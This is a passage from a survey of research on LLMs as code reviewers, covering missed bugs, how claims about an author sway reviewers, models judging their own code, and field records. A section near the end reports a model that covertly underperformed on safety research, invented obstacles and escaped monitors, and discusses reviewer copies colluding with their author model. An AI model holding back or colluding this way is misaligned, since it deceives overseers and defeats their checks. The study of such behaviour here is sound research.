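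When the prompt included the description, all the changed files and many related ones, ChatGPT raised no issue in 56% of the pull requests, up from 4% with less context. It matched only 4% of the human comments, and the meaningful share of its own comments fell to 31%. Greater caution alone should have made its remaining comments more reliable, so the long prompt seems to have made it worse at reviewing as well as less likely to object. GPT-4 Turbo is now well out of date, and current models may not react this way.

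The lowest scores come from reviews of instructions for AI agents rather than code. Files such as `AGENTS.md` tell coding agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to these files. They then gave three agents the changes and the full repositories. OpenCode raised 3.9% of these concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together, the three raised 6.9%.

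Many of the concerns depended on what the project's maintainers wanted. Reviewers asked for missing instructions, objected to trivial ones, or questioned whether a rule should exist. No test can settle such questions, and a maintainer's preference may not appear in the repository. The scoring was also strict, because an agent had to raise the same concern as the reviewer, in the same direction. These results are weak evidence of how well the agents find bugs in code, and Yang, He and Zhou note that such agents are far better at that task.

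Still, some of the agents' misses were more than matters of taste. Code authors had acted on 71% of the missed concerns whose outcome was known. That share is somewhat inflated because the researchers had counted the author's response as one sign that a concern was valid. In one case, a human reviewer objected that an instruction file mentioned a directory that did not exist, while OpenCode praised the same file for its correct folder structure.

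Another case shows how hard it can be to decide who is right. A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term support version. Codex and Claude Code both replied that it was Java 25, which the researchers classified as an invented fact. But Java 25 was released with long-term support in September 2025, so the agents' statement was true by the time they ran, even if it was wrong when the person reviewed the change.

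### Longer lists and missing sound changes

All of these results come from changes with at least one known problem, so they measure misses and not approval bias.

Still, the CRBugBench results suggest that poor sensitivity and reluctance to report both contribute to the misses. On bugs that people had caught before the merge, the first finding was correct in 45.4% of tasks for Opus 4.6 and 48.3% for Opus 5. The gap was much wider when any of the top five findings counted, at 59.1% against 79.6%. Much of Opus 5's advantage on these bugs therefore came from additional findings further down a longer list. On escaped bugs, however, the share of tasks with a correct first finding rose from 27.0% to 36.2%, which a longer list cannot explain.

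Changing the prompt had a similar effect. When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 for a comprehensive review instead of only important findings, it listed an average of 4.7 findings, up from 2.8. Its top-five recall rose by 5.5 percentage points on caught bugs and 6.0 on escaped ones. It processed about as much text as before, so it had probably detected some of the additional bugs the first time and left them out. Opus 5 already wrote long lists and gained almost nothing from the same prompt. Reflexion may also have worked partly by lowering the threshold for reporting, since its instructions stated that the model had likely missed bugs and should keep doubtful findings.

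Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, but the answer key contained only one bug for each, so it is unknown whether the other findings were useful. LLM judges cannot yet settle this. When Pereira and colleagues had three models rate the same comments by GPT-5 mini, one rated 97.5% of them useful and another only 41.7%.

A few benchmarks include changes that are supposed to be sound. For *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) included pull requests in which an LLM found no sign that reviewers had requested a change, and used SZZ to look for bugs the reviewers had missed. These checks make hidden bugs less likely but cannot rule them out. *Sphinx* (2026) has 450 faulty examples and 50 that its creators confirmed to be free of bugs, for which the only correct response is no comment. With only 50 sound examples, the false-alarm rate is imprecise. If a reviewer objected to 10 of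 them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

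## How claims about the author and the change sway reviewers

Reviewers usually know who wrote a change, and the author's description tells them what it is supposed to do. This information, called author framing, affects both people and LLMs even when the code itself stays the same. In an experiment with eight LLMs, such framing changed how readily the models objected to code but barely changed how well they told faulty code from sound code.

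To isolate the effect, researchers keep the code fixed and vary only what they tell the reviewer. Suppose they show the online shop's discount change to 100 developers. They tell 50 of them, chosen at random, that the lead engineer wrote it, and tell the others that a new hire did. If the lead engineer's version gets many more approvals, what reviewers were told about the author must be responsible, because everyone read the same five lines. People remember a change they have already reviewed, so human experiments need different people for each version. The same LLM can review both versions, because it can start again with no memory of the first. As in any test of how readily reviewers object, some of the changes must be sound.

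### Acceptance rates for women and men

Records of everyday reviews lack this control, because different authors submit different code. Terrell, Kofink and colleagues (2017), in *Gender differences and bias in open source*, examined about three million pull requests submitted to GitHub between 2010 and 2015. They learned the authors' genders by matching email addresses to public profiles on a social network. Projects merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

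The pattern changed for outsiders, meaning authors who were not owners or collaborators of the project. Their acceptance rates were lower when their name and picture revealed their gender, by 12.0% for women and 3.8% for men, which left identifiable women below identifiable men. When the researchers compared only pull requests that were similar in size, type and other measured traits, outsider women and men with gender-neutral profiles did about equally well, while among outsiders with identifiable profiles, men were ahead by 1.2%.

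Bias against women among some reviewers would produce this pattern, but the data cannot establish that it did. Nobody checked whether the code was correct. Authors also choose whether to display a photograph and a recognisable name, and those who do may differ in other ways from those who don't. Terrell and colleagues write that their results do not prove bias among individuals.

*The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) also found that reviewers' resistance to a change at Google varies with the author's gender, race or ethnicity, and age. The researchers estimate that the extra resistance takes up more than 1,000 hours of engineers' time a day. Again, the authors being compared wrote different code.

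### Experiments that mislead people about the author

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) controlled the quality of the code and misled 37 students about whether a man, a woman or a machine had written it. The students reviewed code differently depending on its apparent author, and were biased against patches they believed a machine had generated. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), another eye-tracking experiment, found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a patch was automated.

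Both experiments predate the wide use of LLMs for programming. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) updated the design in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before LLM coding tools became available, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional LLM called CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given segment labelled and others saw it unlabelled.

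Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 on a six-line segment, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line one. It did not change how far their eyes jumped between stopping points. Short jumps usually indicate close, line-by-line reading, so participants seem to have spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more closely. But many said in interviews that they had reviewed it more thoroughly.

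However, the label was highlighted on the screen and, besides attributing the code to an author, included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with it. The researchers had planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not count how many each person found, so the experiment does not show whether the extra time helped participants catch more bugs.

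### Hiding authors' names at Google

If authors' names influence reviewers, a team could hide them. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tried this at Google in 2019, in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. Three hundred engineers did 5,217 reviews with a browser extension that removed the author's name from the review tool and related emails. Another 95 engineers reviewed as usual for comparison.

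Even with the author's name hidden, reviewers in ordinary reviews identified the author 77% of the time, usually because of the part of the codebase or the kind of change, or because the author had already spoken to them. They did so only 5% of the time in "readability" reviews, in which Google assigns a random qualified engineer to check that a change follows good practice in its programming language.

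Hiding authors' names did little measurable harm. Reviewers did not take significantly longer than the comparison group, and colleagues later undid changes approved during the experiment no more often than changes the same reviewers had approved before or after it. Of 198 participants who responded about the main benefit, 71 could not name one, but 65 said they had read more carefully because they could not rely on the author's expertise or standing. One admitted to normally being "more willing to give an LGTM" to people they trusted, even without fully understanding the change. The main complaint was a lack of context, such as the reason for a change or how well its author knew the code.

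Murphy-Hill and colleagues showed in an experiment that a large company can hide authors' names from code reviewers with little downside, but that reviewers often still work out who wrote the code. They did not test whether anonymity reduced bias, which would have required a larger study.

### Eight LLMs and three kinds of cue

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed-code design to test five open models (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The main test set contained 435 C and C++ functions with a known security vulnerability and 435 closely matched functions without one. Each model received one function at a time, classified it as safe or vulnerable, and explained the verdict in at most ten words. The researchers also used 2,212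 vulnerable Java and Python functions, with no safe counterparts.

A neutral prompt contained only a request for a verdict. The other prompts added a reassuring or alarming cue. Some cues described the author, for example as a principal security engineer or a newly hired graduate. Others changed the wording of the task. Some of these emphasized the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability, and some directed the model to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to find violations. The remaining cues were claims that an earlier automated check had found the code safe or vulnerable. Each kind of cue had two wordings.

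The researchers measured a model's susceptibility to a kind of cue by comparing its recall under the two versions:

susceptibility = |R(alarming) − R(reassuring)| / R(neutral)

Here R is recall. If a model flags 60% of the vulnerable functions with the neutral prompt, 50% when reassured and 62% when alarmed, its susceptibility is 0.12 / 0.60, or 20%. The researchers averaged this figure over the languages and wordings. Across the eight models, susceptibility was 18.4% for cues about the author, 33.2% for the wording of the task and 23.5% for earlier verdicts. Dividing by neutral recall makes a model that flags few vulnerable functions look more susceptible than one that flags many, even if the same number of verdicts change.

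The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows the percentage of vulnerable C and C++ functions each model flagged with the alarming cue, minus the percentage it flagged with the reassuring one. A negative number means the model flagged more of them with the reassuring cue.

| Model | Author: new graduate v. security expert | Author: first-time v. long-time contributor | Task: harm of misses v. cost of false alarms | Earlier verdict: vulnerable v. safe |
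|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 21 | 36 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 46 | 35 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 26 | 30 | −9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | 1 | 21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 0 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The four gaps of about one point or less are not statistically significant. The author's reputation swayed open models roughly six times as much as commercial ones, whose gaps in this table never exceed four points. But Claude's gap reached 10 points on Java code, where it flagged more vulnerabilities when the author was the expert.

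The wording of the task, chosen by whoever configures the reviewer, has a stronger effect than any claim about the author or the change. Stressing the downsides of false alarms cut recall by an average of 25 points from the neutral level, while stressing the harm of missed vulnerabilities left it almost unchanged. Asking models to find violations raised recall by 16 points. Human reviewers also responded when Braz and colleagues told them to look for security problems. Editing the prompt will probably change an LLM reviewer's strictness more than hiding authors' names.

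A favorable reputation generally lowered recall more than an unfavorable one raised it. Describing the author as a security expert lowered recall in the two Llama models, DeepSeek and Mistral by 7 to 17 points from the neutral level, while describing the author as a new graduate raised it by at most 7 points. When the wording instead described the author's record as a contributor, which covered efficiency and not security, the unfavorable version accounted for more of the gap between the two.

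Cues about the author affected recall most for subtle defects. They shifted it by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that a model can find only by tracing what the program does, such as a division by zero, and by 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. If a model's judgements of subtle defects fall close to its threshold for objecting, a small shift in either direction will change more of those verdicts.

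### Readiness to object, not better detection

The extra detections were not useful in this experiment because false alarms rose about as fast. Across 48 comparisons of an alarming cue with a reassuring one, each additional percentage point of recall came with 0.994 points of additional false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable, stayed between about 0.49 and 0.55. Since half of the functions were vulnerable, flagging them at random would give a precision of 0.50.

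The two measures from signal detection theory make the result easier to interpret. Suppose that with an alarming cue, a model flags 80% of vulnerable functions and 74% of sound ones, and that with a reassuring cue, it flags 60% and 54%. These rates are invented, but they fit the precision the researchers found.

Alarming cue: d′ = 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.20 and c = −(0.84 + 0.64) / 2 = −0.74

Reassuring cue: d′ = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 and c = −(0.25 + 0.10) / 2 = −0.18

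Sensitivity is close to zero in both cases. The criterion moves a long way toward approval but stays negative, so even the reassured model leans toward objecting. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob that controls how much code a model flags.

The low sensitivity also limits what the experiment can show. A model that can hardly distinguish vulnerable functions from sound ones will flag more of both, by similar amounts, when its criterion for flagging code drops. The effects would be less equal for a better reviewer. If a reviewer flags 90% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, raising the criterion by 0.5 would cut recall by about 12 points and false alarms by about 6. Testing whether framing can also reduce a capable reviewer's sensitivity, for instance by discouraging it from looking closely, would require models that perform well without the framing.

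GPT-5.2's explanations are further evidence that the cues did not improve detection. It flagged nine vulnerable functions only when it read that a security expert had written the code. It named the real vulnerability in two of them, was partly right about two more, and was wrong about the other five. One of those five could crash when an input file contained duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a memory problem that did not exist. This still counted as a correct detection in the experiment.

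Individual verdicts can also change even when the average effect is small. Claude flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when they were attributed to a new graduate, and another 15 only when they were attributed to an expert. The researchers interpret this as two opposing influences that cancel out. Some of these changes may be random, though, because a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt.

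An experiment with older models seems to conflict with the volume-knob account, but its results may be compatible with it. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) told four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, that code was free of bugs. Detection of real vulnerabilities fell by 16 to 93 percentage points compared with neutral models. False alarms changed little, but the researchers measured that change by comparing warned models, not reassured ones, with neutral models. Reassurance may therefore have reduced false alarms as well, as it did in the larger experiment.

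All the models in both experiments predate Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-6 family. The commercial models responded weakly to reputation, which suggests that the size of these effects depends heavily on the model. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, the models also had no tools and saw only one function at a time. A review agent could look for evidence in the repository before giving its verdict, which might make it rely less on claims about the author and the change.

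### Did LLM reviewers favour women's code?

Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* that LLM reviewers approved code by women more often than code by men. Participants used an LLM of their choice to write a password checker and to repair a program that validates hashtags. Eleven models then reviewed each of the 97 submissions, 39 from women and 58 from men. The models approved the code in 70.6% of reviews of women's submissions and 62.9% of reviews of men's. The women's submissions passed the tests less often (38.5%, against 43.1% for the men's), but that difference was not statistically significant.

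The prompt contained only the code and the criteria for approval, not the authors' genders, so this was not an experiment on author framing. The models may have responded to a feature of style that correlates with gender, or to a difference in quality that the tests and automated measures did not capture. The result might also have been due to chance.

The reported p-value of 0.008 understates how easily chance could have produced the 7.7-point gap. The significance test treated the 1,067 reviews as independent, but they covered only 97 submissions, and a program that one model approves is more likely to be approved by another. The standard error of the gap would be about 3 percentage points if the reviews were independent. If all eleven models always agreed about a submission, the standard error would be about 10 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The true standard error is somewhere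 between the two. When the researchers separated the results by provider, only the Llama models, accessed through the company Groq, showed a significant gap (52.6% against 36.2%). The gap was 2.7 points for Anthropic's models and 4.1 for OpenAI's.

Another experiment by Janzen and colleagues gave the names "Jack" and "Sarah" to the reviewers or the people asking an LLM for code, so it does not settle the question either. To test whether an author's gender biases reviewers, researchers would have to randomly assign women's and men's names to the same programs.

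A clearer sign of leniency is that the models approved about 66% of the time, although only 40 of the 97 submissions passed the tests. They must have approved failing programs at least 42% of the time, even if they approved every working one. This is partly because the prompt never stated what the program had to do. A reviewer who does not know that a password must include a symbol cannot object when the checker accepts a password without one.

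### When a claim is legitimate evidence

That omission illustrates the best argument for letting reviewers read the author's description. Code shows what a program does, but often not what its author intended. In the discount change, replacing `0` with `None` looks like a mistake until the reviewer reads the reason in the description. Without it, a reviewer might reject a sensible change or fail to notice that the code does something its author never intended.

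The author's reputation can be evidence too. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the expected harm from a reviewer's mistakes:

c = ln(β) / d′, where β = (share of sound changes / share of faulty changes) × (harm of a false rejection / harm of a false acceptance)

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.68, like both reviewers in the introductory example, and a false acceptance does ten times as much harm as a false rejection. If 20% of a newcomer's changes are faulty, β is 0.4 and the best criterion is −0.55. If only 5% of an expert's changes are faulty, β is 1.9 and the best criterion is 0.38. The reviewer should then flag about 92% of the newcomer's faulty changes and 39% of the sound ones, but only 68% of the expert's faulty changes and 11% of the sound ones. Recall and false alarms are both lower for the expert, as they were with the LLMs.

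Shahriar and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a warning should lead to closer inspection, which would not produce more false alarms on sound code, and that an expert's name does not remove a vulnerability. Their first point is too strong, since a reviewer still unsure after a close look may reasonably give some weight to how often such authors make mistakes. The invented explanations are better evidence that the models were not simply estimating risk from who wrote the code, because a reviewer doing that could flag a change as risky without claiming to have found a memory error.

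Even an accurate reputation can be a poor basis for approval. In the example above, the reviewer passes about a third of the expert's faulty changes, compared with 8% of the newcomer's. That minimises the total harm only if the error rates are right, and few teams know them. Approval also then depends on the author's reputation as well as what the reviewer found in the code. If a team already reviews trusted authors' changes more lightly, and the LLM reviewer relaxes its standards for the same reason, the team counts the reputation twice.

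A description is most useful when the reviewer checks the code against it. Seven of the 32 participants in Khojah and colleagues' experiment used the supposed LLM prompt this way, and their eyes moved back and forth between the prompt and the code. In one labelled function, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin but a comment in the code described a conversion to Fahrenheit, a mismatch that a reader comparing the two would notice. Other participants used the prompt as documentation for understanding the code, which saves effort but can lead a reviewer to see what the author meant instead of what the code does. The agents in CRBugBench that endorsed a mistaken description of a Selenium change may also have relied on the description to understand the code.

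Some statements in a description deserve more trust than others. Only the author can explain why the shop wants to return `None`, but a reviewer can check a claim that the rest of the code can handle `None` by searching for the calls to `discount_for`. An LLM reviewer's instructions could ask it to list the claims it can check against the code and cite the code that supports each one.

### Hiding descriptions and names from an LLM

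In tests, deliberately misleading descriptions have led LLM reviewers to approve faulty changes. Mitropoulos and colleagues also tested remedies. Explicitly telling an interactive assistant to ignore the description and similar information restored detection in every case. For an autonomous agent, removing the description and adding such instructions restored detection in about 94% of cases.

Those pull requests were all faulty, so the results cannot show how hiding descriptions affects reviews of sound changes. Without knowing a change's purpose, a reviewer might raise more false alarms and miss bugs that are only apparent when the intent is known. As a compromise, a team could have an LLM review the code alone, save its findings, and then show it the description. The second review could find more problems or correct misunderstandings, and the team would still have the objections from the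 first. This costs more because the model reviews each change twice.

An author's name is easier to withhold from an LLM than from a colleague, who may already know from conversation who wrote the change. The software that assembles the model's prompt can leave the name out, but an agent with access to the repository's history could still find it there, or infer it from who usually edits a file, as Google's reviewers did. A team can check whether the name affects the verdict by running the same review several times with different names and comparing the results.

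Reviewers occasionally need to know something about the author. Google's extension had a button that revealed the author's name, and reviewers pressed it in about 1% of reviews, sometimes because a change granted someone access or added an owner and they had to know who it was. Many participants also wanted to see the author's time zone, or whether the author was on their team, while the name stayed hidden. An LLM reviewer could similarly receive the relevant fact, such as whether the author has permission to edit an access list, without the author's name or job title.

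## LLMs reviewing code written by LLMs

LLMs now often write code changes, and sometimes the same LLM reviews the change it wrote. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe in 2026. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

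People usually remain involved. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying flags removes false alarms but does not catch bugs the AI missed. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, so many teams would not notice if those misses became more common.

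Using LLMs both to write and to review code creates three separate risks. The reviewing model may favour its own output. It may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the code, and so miss the same bugs. The model writing the code may also do worse work than it is capable of, without disclosing it.

### Measuring leniency toward a model's own code

A model that approves its own code more often than other code is not necessarily biased, because its code may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that if a model's output is always better than a weaker model's, it would be right to prefer its own every time.

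Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, allowed for quality by running tests. Eight LLMs wrote Java and Python functions, then judged their own functions, each other's and some written by people. For each judge and author, the researchers calculated a bias coefficient:

bias coefficient = mean verdict − mean test outcome

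The coefficient is the share of programs a model judges correct minus the share that pass their tests. If a model writes ten programs, five of which pass, and judges seven correct, its coefficient is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, so it overrates its own work. The coefficient also equals the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the number of programs. It therefore measures net leniency rather than accuracy. If the model accepted all five faulty programs and rejected all five sound ones, its coefficient would be 0, although every verdict would be wrong.

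Three of the eight models were too poor at judging code for their results to mean much. The other five had these coefficients on Java:

| Judge | Own code | Other LLMs' code (average) | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.47 |

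The judges overrated LLM-written code in general, but three of the five rated their own slightly less generously. Only GPT-4 Turbo showed a statistically significant preference for its own code, and Crupi and colleagues classed the effect size as negligible.

The negative figures for human code are partly a result of the study's design, so they are weaker evidence of prejudice against people than they appear. The researchers kept only problems whose human solution passed its tests. With no faulty human code to accept, a judge could err only by rejecting working code, so the coefficient could not rise above 0. GPT-4 Turbo's −0.47 means that it rejected 47% of the working human functions.

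Comparing only working code is fairer, but some difference remains. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 28% of all Java functions that passed their tests, whoever wrote them, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the working LLM-written ones. The researchers suggest this is because human code looks less natural to an LLM. Another possible reason is that the working LLM code came only from problems that LLMs could solve, while the human code also covered harder ones.

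### Telling a model that the code is its own

All of those judges are now well out of date, and the experiment did not separate a judge's response to the supposed author from its response to the code itself. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested only the response to the supposed author. Its judges compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same coding problem. A note attributed the answer shown first to the judge's own model family and the other to a different system, regardless of who had written them. A judge that favoured its own family would become more accurate when the answer attributed to that family was correct and less accurate when it was incorrect.

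Neither open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, showed this pattern on any of the three tasks (judging new code, repairs and tests). The researchers tested a third judge, a proprietary GPT model, only where the labelled answer was correct. Its accuracy on new code was 80.0% without the note and 79.9% with it.

The family label hardly influenced Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, but other notes influenced it greatly. When the note instead described the first answer as confident in tone and the second as hesitant, the model's accuracy on new code rose from 61% to 93% if the first answer was right, and fell from 44% to 8% if it was wrong. The Qwen models have only three or four billion parameters and are far smaller than the leading commercial models, so they are weak evidence about the products that teams use.

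Larger models did favor code presented as their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) simulated a developer asking a coding agent to check its own work before a merge. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote patches for real software issues and rated patches for correctness from 0 to 10. They rated their own patches higher than the same patches attributed to other models. The change in average rating doesn't show how many more faulty patches would pass, because that depends on the score a team requires for approval.

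Starting the review in a new session, without the conversation in which the model wrote the code, is an easy precaution, but the benefit may be small. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in new and original sessions and found no significant difference in F1, a score that combines recall and precision (28.6% in a new session, 27.1% in the original session). The reviewer in the new session also did not see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

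### Style without a name

A model might still recognise and favour its own code when nobody names the author. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed each model two anonymous solutions to a short Python problem, one of them its own, and asked which was better. Other models judged the same pairs. All the judges should tend to prefer a better solution, so a model's preference for its own solution counts as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the other judges' preference for that solution.

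Only one of the four pairs of models showed a clear bias toward a judge's own solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 64.2% of the time. The gap was about as large when both solutions passed their tests or both failed, so differences in correctness did not explain it. When the choice was between solutions by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, all three judges chose GPT-5's about 71% of the time.

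Claude's preference for its own solutions seems to have been mostly a preference for documentation. When only one solution included a docstring, a short description at the start of a function, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. It also usually chose the documented solution when both came from other models. After the researchers removed comments, docstrings and type annotations and gave local variables neutral names, Claude chose its own solution 47.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for Gemini.

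The models were also poor at recognising their own work. When asked whether they had written a single solution, they scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. When they had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to pick the longer one. This may help explain why *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges showed more self-preference on coding problems for outputs they identified as their own. A judge that favours long, well-documented code may both identify it as its own and rate it highly.

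Most of Barkhordar and Thapa's judges were small or fast models, and the solutions in the study averaged only 7 to 20 lines. Still, the results suggest that a model from another company would not necessarily be a more neutral reviewer, since it may be biased toward the same style.

### When two reviewers miss the same bugs

An entirely impartial reviewer can still have the author's blind spots. The arithmetic is the same for any two checks. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same bugs, both miss 30%, and the second review adds nothing. When both have the same miss rate m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

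m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers who each miss 30% would together miss 19.5%, more than twice the figure for independent misses.

As with human readers, some correlation is unavoidable because some bugs are hard for everyone. Two copies of one model also have the same training, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge. A new session removes the memory of writing the code but not those gaps. If a model changed the shop's `discount_for` without searching for the code that uses it, another copy might skip the search too.

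Song measured this overlap by planting 150 errors in 30 short pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the pieces were Python code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. A Claude review in a new session found 56 errors, and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. If each had caught errors independently of the other, they would have found about 96 together, so even models from different companies tended to miss the same errors.

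Two Claude reviews together found only 64 errors, the same number as a single GPT-5.4 review, so the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than the benefit of using two different models. Song found that the mixed pair's advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was about four percentage points and not statistically significant. The scoring may also have understated what the Claude reviews found, because a program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords and many of the Claude reviews were in English.

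### Reviews from one model or several

Yang and colleagues compared reviews from one model with reviews from several on real changes, using CRBugBench, the benchmark of historical bugs in which the best agent found about 72%. An additional agent combined several independent reviews into one list. The reviews came either from GPT-5.6 Sol alone or from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often the top five findings included the known bug.

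| Set-up | Bugs caught before merge | Escaped bugs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| One review by GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to be comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

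Using different models gave no advantage here. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol did about one point better than three by different models, a difference that could easily be chance, though the mixed group put the right bug first slightly more often. A single review with a prompt that asked for more findings was the cheapest option, and it matched or beat every combination.

If the three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews had missed bugs independently, at least one of them would have found about 96% of the bugs caught before the merge and 87% of the escaped ones. The combined reviews found far fewer. Shared misses are probably one reason, but the agent that combined the reviews may also have discarded correct findings. Its lists averaged three to four findings, hardly more than a single review. A team that kept every finding might gain more from a second model, but it would also get more false alarms.

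### Does the reviewer need to be someone else?

Human review usually requires a colleague's approval because authors may repeat their own mistakes. Someone who misunderstood a requirement will check the code against the same misunderstanding. But the evidence that a colleague finds more defects than the author is weaker than this near-universal rule suggests. Developers in the Personal Software Process courses who slowly reviewed their own code found more than half of its defects, and McIntosh and colleagues linked approval by the author alone to later defects in only one of three releases. The students who inspected Java code showed that a second reader does find additional defects, but fewer than we would expect if the two readers missed defects independently.

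An LLM reviewer's ability may matter more than whether it wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and returned a final program.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Sound drafts broken | Final pass rate |
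|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own faulty drafts, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes when it rereads its code. Claude repaired somewhat more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts. GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude at repairing Claude's faulty drafts, and it broke 13 of Claude's working ones, so requiring a different model as the reviewer would have made Claude's code worse.

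The experiment tested both detection and rewriting. Reviewers had to return a program even if they found nothing wrong. One of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the code. A reviewer that could only comment would not break code directly, but an author might break it by following the reviewer's mistaken advice.

### An author model that holds back

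Reviewers normally assume that the author tried to do the job well. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that this was not always true of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

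The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. But the model did less without saying so, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly failed to detect this.

A reviewer that is a copy of the author might recognise the work and deliberately let it pass. Barkhordar and Thapa call their results moderately reassuring on this point, because the models they tested could not reliably identify their own code. They cite an experiment in which recognition was also weak without training, but a monitor trained to recognise its own model's code could collude effectively even without the comments.

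The risk of collusion is a reason to choose a reviewer model different from the author model, even if both miss the same ordinary bugs. But no reviewer can tell from a single incomplete change whether the author deliberately held back or found the task too hard. To find out, a team would have to compare the author's work on many similar tasks.

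## Records of LLM reviewers in daily use

Many projects have decided on code changes faster since they began using LLM reviewers. It is unknown whether fewer bugs now get through review, because most records cover only how developers responded to the reviewers' comments. The reported rates range from 7% of comments accepted to 74% resolved, and much of that difference comes from how acceptance is defined.

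### Faster decisions in 207 projects

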